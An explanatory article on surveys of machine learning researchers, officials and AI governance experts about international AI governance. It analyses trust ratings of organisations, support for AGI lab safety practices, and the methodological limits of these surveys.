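# Surveys of expert and elite preferences on international AI governance

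## What these surveys ask and whom they ask

International AI governance is the body of rules, agreements and organizations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it exists only as proposals for treaties and agencies that no government has adopted. Since 2019, researchers and policy institutes have surveyed scientists who build machine learning systems, specialists in AI governance, foreign policy experts and national security officials about their views on such proposals. Some of these studies are expert surveys, in which researchers choose respondents for their knowledge of a subject, not to represent a whole population. Others survey elites, people whose position gives them influence over policy, such as officials, legislators, senior advisers and company leaders.

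Survey results usually reach a wider audience as a single line, for instance that experts want an international body for AI. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In October 2023, they asked these researchers who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI. Respondents could choose companies, national governments, or a third option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations. More than half chose the third. The paper's one-sentence summary is that voters and experts agree that international bodies should govern AI risks. That is fair shorthand, but a respondent who chose the third option may have had in mind a treaty with no organization attached,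 or a nonprofit with no treaty. Respondents were also not asked whether they expected any of these arrangements to happen.

Some sources report expert views without counting them. Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* summarizes an October 2025 conference at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs. It reports that experts recommended starting cooperation where states' mutual interests are strongest. As is normal for a conference summary, it doesn't indicate how many participants agreed.

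### Trust, support, expectation, endorsement

Suppose governments are discussing an International AI Inspectorate, which would send staff into the data centers where companies train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. A pollster could put four quite different questions about it to the same person:

- Trust: "How much confidence do you have that the inspectorate would act in the public interest?"
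- Support: "Should your government join an agreement that lets the inspectorate into data centers on its territory?"
- Expectation: "How likely is it that the inspectorate will carry out its first inspection before 2035?"
- Endorsement: "Will you sign, under your own name, an open letter calling on governments to found the inspectorate?"

A person can reasonably answer yes to any one of these questions and no to the others. Someone may trust an actor without wanting it to do a particular job. A researcher, for example, may think highly of the inspectors but believe that inspections would miss everything important. Someone else may have little faith in the inspectorate but still want it because the alternative is companies inspecting themselves.

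Supporting an arrangement always means preferring it to some alternative. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public attitudes, defines preferences as comparative evaluations that are stable enough to guide choice but can change with context and new information. A respondent might favor an inspectorate if the alternative is no oversight, but not if it is a strong national regulator, so the answer depends on which alternative they have in mind, even when the question doesn't mention one.

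Surveys easily blur the distinction between support and trust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who *should* manage the risks, a question about support for a division of responsibility, but in their discussion they describe the answers partly as a matter of whom people trust.

Expecting an agreement is different from supporting it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft and argue for a treaty to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they also write that the political will for it does not exist. On the inspectorate questionnaire, they would presumably score high on support and low on near-term expectation. An official who dreads the inspectorate but thinks it is coming would do the opposite.

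People who sign a public statement endorse wording that someone else chose. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention any institution. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites it in proposing a moratorium on dangerous AI development, but signing the statement did not mean endorsing that proposal. A statement of late 2025 came closer to a policy by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public buy-in. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed. Nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined, so the number of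 signatures cannot be used to calculate a percentage of experts who support it.

### The arrangements

"International governance" covers a wide range of things a respondent might be for or against. In 2023 the researchers Maas and Villalobos found seven institutional models in the literature, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026); they include bodies that enforce restrictions, bodies that coordinate national policy and bodies that build scientific consensus. For reading surveys, a rougher list of six arrangements is enough:

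- National regulation. Each state writes and enforces its own rules for companies on its territory. Surveys often offer this as the alternative to international measures, although most international measures would need it too.
- A US-China agreement. The two states where most frontier development takes place settle something between themselves. It could be as modest as a confidence-building measure, a step such as information sharing that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds.
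- A UN-led process. Nearly every state has a seat. The outcome may be a dialogue, a set of principles or a negotiation, and a respondent who favors the process has not thereby favored any outcome.
- A binding treaty with inspections. A binding treaty creates legal obligations between states; the inspections are an addition that many treaties lack.
- An international agency. This is a standing organization with its own staff.
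- A halt to development. States forbid work beyond some level of capability or scale, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold.

The agency is probably the vaguest item here. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for a similar AI body in 2023. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists many other precedents from the literature, including the civil aviation organization ICAO, the climate panel IPCC and the physics laboratory CERN, which do very different work. For example, the Commission on Frontier AI proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would convene experts to assess the evidence, as the IPCC does for climate, which is a very different job from inspecting data centers.

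Even the phrase "an IAEA for AI" calls for two judgments, one about AI and one about the IAEA, so a respondent who rejects it may simply have a low opinion of nuclear inspections. Critics object that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, that AI moves faster than institutions respond, and that states share no view of the danger comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. They also object that inspectors can count nuclear material, but software is intangible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) disputes the claim that the IAEA has failed, arguing that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and watching for violations.

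An agency and a treaty can also be set up separately. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the IAEA already existed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 widened its mandate. Some writers doubt that states will ratify any AI treaty in the short to medium term and would prefer that states coordinate through the existing patchwork of institutions and initiatives.

A single "yes" to a treaty can cover many provisions, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the initial members of its Executive Council. The coalition would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. By the paper's estimate, training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model,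 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. The agreement would also forbid some research, because better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate.

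The proposal by Scher and colleagues combines a US-China agreement, a treaty with inspections, and a halt, and every member would need domestic law to carry it out. Many people might accept the inspections but reject the research ban. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures, so someone could support the first stage and oppose the last. A survey item that reads "I support an international treaty on AI" would group all these people together.

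### Why ask these people

Machine learning researchers are worth surveying for their technical knowledge. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a report on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, calls the views of those closest to the technology crucial, given how uncertain its opportunities and threats are. Researchers know things that bear on whether an agreement could work, such as how far algorithms can substitute for chips. They also have some power, since they can choose whom to work for. Staff at AI companies have more of both, since they see unreleased systems and would be the ones inspected under any inspection regime.

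National security officials matter because they would have to carry out the policy. An agreement like Scher's would depend on intelligence services to find hidden chips, and a service that thinks the search is hopeless or unwise can do a lot to make it fail. Foreign policy experts know how states bargain and often advise the negotiators. AI governance specialists draft many of the proposals that legislators eventually see.

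Officials who have no part in treaties can still influence AI policy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. They point out that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law, and that people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians on polarized issues. Of the officials surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Influence over policy and knowledge of the subject are different qualifications, so choosing respondents for one does not ensure the other.

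An old objection to all this is that even real expertise gives nobody special authority over political choices. The philosopher David Estlund calls the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy, and asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that although we defer to doctors, their right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Most people never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis, and expertise that reasonable people are free to doubt cannot provide it. In a Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan (2006), Estlund also argued that experts as a group may share some unnoticed trait that distorts their moral judgment, and that it would be hasty to suppose we have already found all such traits. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006)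 that if you can accurately say you know best, that seems a better claim than saying there are more of you.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist who wrote about the control of nuclear weapons, argued that rule by experts would require rulers with technical means, moral knowledge of the public good, and the will to pursue it. Training in machine learning provides at most some of the technical means. A Mercatus Center commentary criticizes American officials for repeatedly letting technologists lead on AI policy.

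In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a later paper from the UCL survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of where AI is heading. They cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed.

Estlund's objection seems right, but these surveys still have plenty of uses. Engineers' answers are evidence on questions that are partly technical, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. But whether a country should accept foreign inspectors in exchange for lower risk is a question about values, and an engineer's opinion on it is one among many. The objection hardly applies to surveys of officials, because officials' preferences help predict what governments will do, whether or not those preferences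 are wise.

### A few survey terms

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers choose people to invite. Such a list may exist for voters, but none exists for AI researchers, so survey teams build one. The UCL team collected 43,325 articles from a website where AI researchers post their papers, extracted the names of 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. It could not invite AI researchers who had posted nothing there in the relevant four years. The team calls this a convenience sample, which is a sample of people it could reach, where each AI researcher's chance of being selected is unknown.

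The response rate is the share of those invited who answered, and studies differ on what counts as answering. In the UCL survey, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the number who started. Counting only those who finished would give 5.3%. A low rate matters most when the people who answer think differently from those who don't, because this biases the results (nonresponse bias).

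An agreement scale has respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a claim. Hatz and colleagues used one for the statement "AI should be regulated by the government", and agreement among local officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Respondents can agree with every claim in a survey without having to choose between them. A forced-choice question makes them pick one option, as in the October 2023 question about companies, governments and international institutions. Someone who supports a role for all three can name only one, so the results understate support for the other two.

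## Whom machine learning researchers trust to manage AI

The main evidence on trust comes from a survey run from 16 September to 13 October 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The survey drew its sample from researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning. Some had papers at the 2018 conferences, while others had papers at the 2015 conferences and had already answered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues.

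Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers and offered respondents a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card. Of these researchers, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Fewer answered any single question, with 434 rating the trustworthiness of actors and 284 answering the question about AI safety.

To check for nonresponse bias, the team collected public information on 446 randomly chosen nonrespondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be PhD students (33% against 20%). They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of productivity and citations (14 against 20). Zhang and colleagues see no worrying response bias in these differences. That seems fair for careers, but researchers with the same job and citation count may differ in their interest in governance, which could affect whether they respond. The sampling frame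 also leans toward theory and machine learning, and probably misses many people who build products.

### The trust question

Respondents were asked to suppose that certain organizations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and to rate how much they trusted each "to do so in the best interests of the public". The options were no trust at all (scored 0), not too much (1), a fair amount (2), a great deal (3) and "I don't know". Each respondent saw five organizations drawn at random from a list of about twenty, so most scores are based on 100 to 130 ratings.

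The last column below gives the ratings of American adults in a 2018 survey, where it covered the same actor.

| Actor | Researchers, 2019 (0–3) | Number of ratings | US public, 2018 (0–3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-governmental scientific organizations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | 104 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research organization like CERN | 2.08 | 114 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 114 | – |
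| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 103 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 122 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 113 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 118 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 99 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 131 | 1.20 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | 100 | – |
| Apple | 1.05 | 117 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 113 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 108 | 1.22 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | 106 | – |
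| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 56 | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 116 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 104 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 131 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 134 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 115 | – |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US only) | 0.30 | 60 | – |

Adjacent scores in this table are often too close to rank with confidence. The margin of error on a typical score is between 0.1 and 0.2, so OpenAI's place above Microsoft is weak evidence that researchers trust it more. The evidence that they trust the EU more than the UN is stronger (p = 0.010).

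Only two actors, both scientific organizations, scored above 2. Respondents gave their highest score to AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers like themselves. The second-highest went to a hypothetical intergovernmental AI research organization, which the questionnaire described as "similar to CERN". The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, came close behind the EU. Zhang and colleagues note that the scientific organizations played a fairly small part in developing and managing AI at the time. Researchers may have rated them so highly partly because organizations with little power have had few chances to misuse it.

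Companies received an average trust rating of 0.98, but ratings varied widely. Respondents trusted OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google more than they trusted the US government. They rated Facebook far below the other American companies, and the three Chinese companies significantly below every American company except Facebook.

Machine learning researchers had little trust in governments and even less in militaries. The government of the country where they worked scored 1.33, and its military scored 0.83.

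Zhang and colleagues replaced missing and "I don't know" answers with an average, and their tables don't show how many such answers there were for each actor. Some respondents had probably never heard of the Partnership on AI. The averages also don't show that researchers were more divided about the UN than about scientific organizations such as AAAI. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 for ratings of the UN, against 0.6 for scientific organizations.

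### Differences by background

Where respondents took their first degree mattered more than where they worked. After adjusting for which actors each respondent was shown, Zhang and colleagues found that those with first degrees from China gave scores 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than everyone else. Much of the gap concerned Chinese companies, which respondents educated in China gave an average of 1.29 and those educated in the United States gave 0.46. But the China-educated group also trusted Western companies more, at 1.56 against 1.16, so loyalty to their home country can't fully explain the gap.

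Respondents with first degrees from China gave the Chinese government an average trust score of 1.30 (14 people), while those with first degrees from the United States gave it 0.14 (27 people). Very few respondents did research in China, so the first group consists largely of people who had left, and their answers are weak evidence of what researchers in China think.

The groups were closer on international bodies. Those educated in China gave the UN 1.85 and those educated in America gave it 1.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents with Asian first degrees gave the EU 2.15 and those with European first degrees gave it 1.96, so Europeans don't seem to account for its high score. North American graduates gave it 1.68. Each of these averages comes from about 30 people.

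Zhang and colleagues found no general difference in trust between academic and industry researchers, though some individual scores differed. OpenAI, for example, scored 1.55 among academics and 1.21 among industry researchers, but only 19 industry researchers rated it.

### The American public and the military

Two of the same researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had earlier run the 2018 survey in the table's last column. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Most respondents supported developing AI but expressed deep concerns about its future, according to *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024).

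The public and the researchers disagreed most about the US military. Americans gave it 1.56, which tied with university researchers for the public's highest score, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. Researchers trusted the UN more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. Both groups ranked Facebook last among the American companies.

The two surveys used slightly different questions. The 2018 survey asked about some actors' ability to *develop* AI in the public interest, about others' ability to *manage* its development and use, and about some in both roles. It asked about the military only as a developer and about the UN only as a manager. The survey of researchers asked about shaping "development and use", which covers both roles. A person might trust the Pentagon to build a system responsibly but not to manage everyone else's, so the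 2018 wording may have raised the military's rating somewhat. The public rated companies in both roles, but the published averages are not fully consistent. Facebook's combined score is 0.78, which is lower than both of the scores that go into it, 0.85 and 0.91. A difference of a tenth of a point doesn't affect the comparison, but the figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

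Wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.83 points on a scale of 3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public's score reflects Americans' general trust in their military. In a 2019 Pew poll, 83% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public interest, so the public's 2018 score may have little to do with AI.

Nationality could account for part of the researchers' lower trust in the US military, since many people who do research in the United States grew up elsewhere. Respondents with American first degrees did rate the military higher, at 0.92, though that figure is still far below 1.56 and comes from only 17 people.

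The public's scores in the table all fall between 0.78 and 1.56, so even the military, which the public trusted most, got less than "a fair amount" of confidence. The researchers' scores cover much more of the scale.

Location can't explain the difference in trust in the UN, because researchers working in the United States rated it 1.77, about the same as researchers overall. Education might explain it, since the comparison uses raw averages and machine learning researchers have far more schooling than the average American adult. American chemists or historians, who were not surveyed, might have rated the UN and the Pentagon in much the same way.

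### Safety, weapons and publication

Of the 284 survey respondents who answered a question about AI safety research, 68% thought the tech industry, academics, governments and others should give it higher priority "relative to today". This includes 38% who chose "more" and 30% who chose "much more". Another 24% thought the current level was about right, and 5% wanted less.

Before answering, respondents read that such research tries to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator wants. The examples were making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and making sure that their behavior matches what the operator intends. The description didn't mention catastrophe or regulation, so an engineer who only wants software that works could readily choose "much more".

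In the 2016 survey, 49% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise to 68% as significant growth in concern, but they also say that a changed definition may have caused it. The 2016 definition described research aimed mainly at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave long-term existential risk as an example. Respondents can support safety research under the newer definition while agreeing with much less. This surely accounts for some of the 19-point rise, but the data can't show how much.

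The answers about military work fit the low trust in militaries, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three kinds of project:

- Lethal autonomous weapons, meaning systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. 58% strongly opposed this work and another 16% somewhat opposed it.
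- Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. Here 41% opposed the work and 28% supported it.
- Logistics software for moving and storing military supplies. Only 14% opposed this, and 44% supported it.

Many researchers who distrusted their military were presumably still willing to see colleagues work on its logistics, since they objected mostly to work on weapons.

People who opposed a type of work then chose what they would do if their own organization took it up. For autonomous weapons, 31% of everyone asked said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are predictions about a hypothetical employer, and resigning is harder than saying one would. In 2018, however, more than 3,000 Google employees did sign a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision project, and Google let the contract lapse. In the survey, 59% supported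 Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of researchers agreed that research institutions should practice "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of adverse impact, though only 20% agreed strongly and about a third disagreed. They described the review as a discussion of the ethics of publishing that includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour, and can change what gets published. Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have higher priority.

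The team also asked which parts of a project researchers should share. Eighty-four percent of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The question was topical in 2019 because OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of malicious use. Laboratories and universities would carry out pre-publication review themselves, so someone could favor it in order to keep governments out.

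### Does trust in the UN mean support for global regulation?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers place relatively high trust in international organizations to manage AI in the public interest. That phrasing is slightly more positive than the wording of their survey question. They do not interpret the UN and EU scores as a call for global regulation.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that each organization was capable of shaping AI, and then asked about its intentions. They explain in a footnote that they wanted to measure belief in an organization's benevolence and integrity. A researcher who considers the UN well-meaning but hopelessly slow could honestly give it a 3 and still vote against every proposal to put it in charge.

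Respondents also rated each actor separately, so nobody had to choose between the UN and a national regulator. With five actors drawn from about twenty, only 5 or 6 percent of respondents would have seen both the UN and the US government. Someone who trusts the UN more than the US government may still want the US government to write the rules, because it has courts and inspectors, and voters can remove it from office.

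The EU is an even weaker proxy because it is a regional union whose rules bind its own members and companies that do business there. Zhang and colleagues also meant the term to cover institutions within the EU's borders, such as universities, but the answer option just read "The European Union (EU)". A high score could therefore reflect confidence in the EU as a regulator or in European science.

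Judging by these scores, if governments proposed an AI body under the UN, researchers like these would probably suspect its motives less than those of a body run by the US government or Google. This matters to anyone who needs researchers to cooperate, for instance by advising inspectors or working for an agency. Even so, an average of 1.74 is below "a fair amount of trust", and the scores don't show whether respondents wanted a binding treaty, an agency or a halt.

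Another part of the questionnaire comes closer to measuring support. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage thirteen issues over the next ten years, again on a scale from 0 to 3. The item "Develop treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" scored 2.47. This is evidence that researchers wanted a treaty, but only on one kind of weapon. The score was also typical, since most of the thirteen items scored around 2.5.

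Researchers gave "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" a score of 1.77, by far the lowest of the thirteen items, while the American public gave it 2.52. The researchers' low score would be surprising if they were eager for international rules, since any agreement on advanced AI would have to deal with that rivalry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. Respondents with Chinese first degrees rated the issue higher, at 2.26, and those with European first degrees rated it lower, at 1.59.

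Machine learning researchers may well want global regulation, but the 2019 trust scores don't show whether they do. Better evidence that they do comes from October 2023, when Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave conference authors a forced choice that was at least about who *should* manage the risks.

### Since 2019

A limited search found no later survey that repeats the trust question, so it is unknown whether the trust scores have changed. In newer studies, such as a poll that had professors choose a regulator and Pew's 2025 survey of AI experts, researchers mostly answer questions about policies. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers rated proposals about AI that might have subjective experiences. They leaned toward having developers put safeguards in place now (an average of 0.79, where zero is neutral), but were almost exactly neutral on whether governments should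 pass regulation now (−0.09). The subject is narrow, and the scores aren't comparable with those from 2019. They do show that researchers can want precautions without wanting a law, so the 68% who favored more safety research did not necessarily favor regulation.

The company scores are probably the most out of date. OpenAI announced in March 2019 that it would stop being a pure nonprofit, six months before researchers gave it the highest score of any company, and some of them may not have noticed. Anthropic is missing from the list because it didn't exist until 2021. The survey also came three years before ChatGPT, when "advanced AI" seemed more remote to most respondents. They rated the EU five years before it adopted its AI Act, so their score of 1.98 is not a judgment of how it regulates AI.

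## Expert support for safety practices at companies building AGI

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what AI companies should do, conducted by a team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The team invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a much smaller sample than in the 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whom they trusted. Respondents rated 50 statements, almost all in the form "AGI labs should do X".

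The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "AGI labs" meant organizations with the stated goal of building it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The team also counted Microsoft and Meta, because they did similar research.

### The experts and the statements

Schuett and colleagues first chose sectors, then organizations within each sector, then people within each organization, and finally added some experts from outside those organizations. They call this a purposive sample, meaning that they picked people for their knowledge, which they judged by publications and job roles. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

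The response rate was 55%, compared with 17% in the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Personal contact probably helped. The team invited the same 92 people to a workshop, reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the questionnaire, and sent more emails in the last three days.

Of the respondents, 25 said they worked at an AGI company, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits. Nobody said they worked in government. People could name more than one sector, so 51 people gave 57 answers. The paper reports the AGI company share as 43.9%, which is a share of answers. As a share of people it is 49%, so about half the respondents worked at the kind of company whose safety practices the survey covered.

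Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though the 18 unnamed respondents may include staff from those companies. None of the 33 listed an affiliation in China.

The team drew its statements from companies' existing and planned practices, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, and each optional statement got 36 to 39 answers. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

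Answers ranged from "strongly disagree" (scored −2) to "strongly agree" (2), with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0. Respondents could also choose "I don't know", which counted toward the percentages but not the averages.

### What they agreed on

Respondents agreed with nearly everything. The average statement had 85% agreement and a score of 1.39, and only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Seven practices reached 98%:

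- assessing a powerful model's risks before deployment
- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people
- commissioning third-party audits of a model before deployment
- commissioning external red teams, who attack a system to find its flaws
- restricting who can use a powerful model and how
- monitoring deployed systems and their effects on society
- reviewing research internally for potential harms before publishing it

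With 51 respondents, 98% agreement means all but one agreed. The one other response was neutral for risk assessment, "I don't know" for dangerous capabilities, and "somewhat disagree" for third-party audits.

The only practice without majority support was notifying other AGI companies before deploying a powerful model. Of the 38 people who answered, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 didn't know. Low scores in this survey mostly reflect doubt or indifference. Only 6 of 37 people disagreed with the most opposed statement, which was that companies should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models".

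Some of that doubt came from unfamiliar terms. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement on enterprise risk management, a general approach to managing an organization's risks, and Schuett and colleagues say they should have explained it better. 57% of all respondents agreed with the statement, or 76% excluding those who answered "I don't know". The next highest rates of "I don't know" were for notifying people whom a model would harm (22%) and letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment (18%).

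Schuett and colleagues also report that company respondents agreed more on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). In *New Survey*, their summary of the paper, they conclude that the experts closest to the technology appear to agree most, but this result is probably unreliable.

One problem is that the significance test makes a difference between groups look much more certain than it is. The paper reports a Mann-Whitney statistic of 325,295 for 25 people from companies against 13 academics, but the largest possible value for groups of those sizes is 25 × 13 = 325. The test must have treated each person's forty-odd ratings as if they came from different people.

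The averages are also hard to reproduce. Averaging each sector's scores across all the statements in the paper's table gives about 1.42 for company respondents, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. The table covers 11 academics and the text counts 13, but two people are unlikely to explain the difference from the reported averages. The safest reading is that all three groups supported the list about equally.

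### Outside and international oversight

Thirty of the 50 statements describe steps a company would take by itself, such as guarding against espionage, appointing a chief risk officer or releasing a model in stages. Five are about informing the public or people whom a model would harm. Two concern security and risk management standards, such as those from ISO, an international standards body, and NIST, an American agency.

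The other 13 involve outside checks, rival companies or governments. In the table below, "others" are the 22 respondents, mostly in academia or civil society, whom the paper compares with company staff.

| Practice | Agreement | Mean, company staff | Mean, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams | 98% | 1.76 | 1.73 |
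| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other AGI companies | 96% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Increase external scrutiny as capabilities grow | 94% | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Pay outsiders for finding flaws (bug bounties) | 94% | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| Share security information with other AGI companies | 92% | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Publish the results of external scrutiny | 89% | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Commission third-party audits of company governance | 86% | 1.30 | 1.42 |
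| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 84% | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 78% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 73% | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Let researchers from other AGI companies examine models before deployment | 59% | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Notify other AGI companies before deployment | 42% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The checks with the most support are those a company would commission for itself. Support is lower for telling a government about a training run or release in advance, and it drops most among company staff, who seem more comfortable with scrutiny from rivals than from governments. This pattern is suggestive at best, because Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement, though with groups this small they could easily have missed a real one.

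The team deliberately did not specify which "state actor" it meant, and suspects that this uncertainty lowered support for registering training runs. American respondents could have been thinking of a US agency and British respondents of a UK one. None of the 50 statements mentions a treaty, an international agency or inspections by foreign governments.

Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were not on the list. One respondent proposed that companies report to an international non-governmental organization committed to human rights and democratic values, the only suggestion that mentions an international body. Another suggested that companies consider caps on model size. Some treaty drafts would impose such caps on everyone, but this suggestion would leave the decision to each company.

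The survey shows support for company practices and a modest amount of domestic oversight, but not for international governance. A company that commissions an audit chooses the auditor, agrees on the terms, and can hire someone else the next year, whereas it would have no such control over inspectors sent by a coalition of states.

The workshop discussion came closer to the reasons people give for international agreements. Participants thought companies might accept lower profits for more safety only if their competitors did too, and they worried about the argument that a less responsible company will build AGI first. Some suggested binding regulation to put pressure on companies. National law can deal with this problem among companies in one country, but not between American and Chinese companies. The workshop notes don't mention a treaty or record how many people held each view.

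### The Unjournal evaluations

Two years later, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous reviews of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated it highly and considered it useful for policy, and note a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) calls the choice of respondents a key limitation, because safety-minded people may be over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged that their list of experts was probably biased toward people they knew, that it leaned strongly toward those with a record in AGI safety and governance, and that those who answered might differ from those who didn't. They recommended that later surveys include specialists in fields such as safety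 engineering, aviation and nuclear power, as well as more junior people.

The choice of whom to invite limits what "expert consensus" can mean here. An engineer who considers AGI a distraction probably would not have been invited, and might have rejected the premise of the questions. The 51 responses are good evidence about a small professional community that had a lot of influence on AI policy in 2023, but poor evidence about AI researchers in general.

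The second evaluator questioned the choice of statements. The team took some of them from what AGI companies already did or planned, and those companies' employees were the largest group among those surveyed. In passages quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, the evaluator says this design could itself produce agreement, and asks for explicit criteria for including a statement.

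The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain all of the agreement. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any AGI company had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Company respondents still endorsed all three, with average scores of 1.61, 1.53 and 1.12, so some of their support was for practices their employers apparently hadn't adopted.

The most damaging objection is that the statements are worded too abstractly. The first evaluator argues that they capture agreement in principle without making respondents face the tradeoffs of real governance, and asks whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. The questionnaire doesn't mention delay or cost, so a respondent who would accept a two-day audit and one who would accept a six-month audit could both choose "strongly agree".

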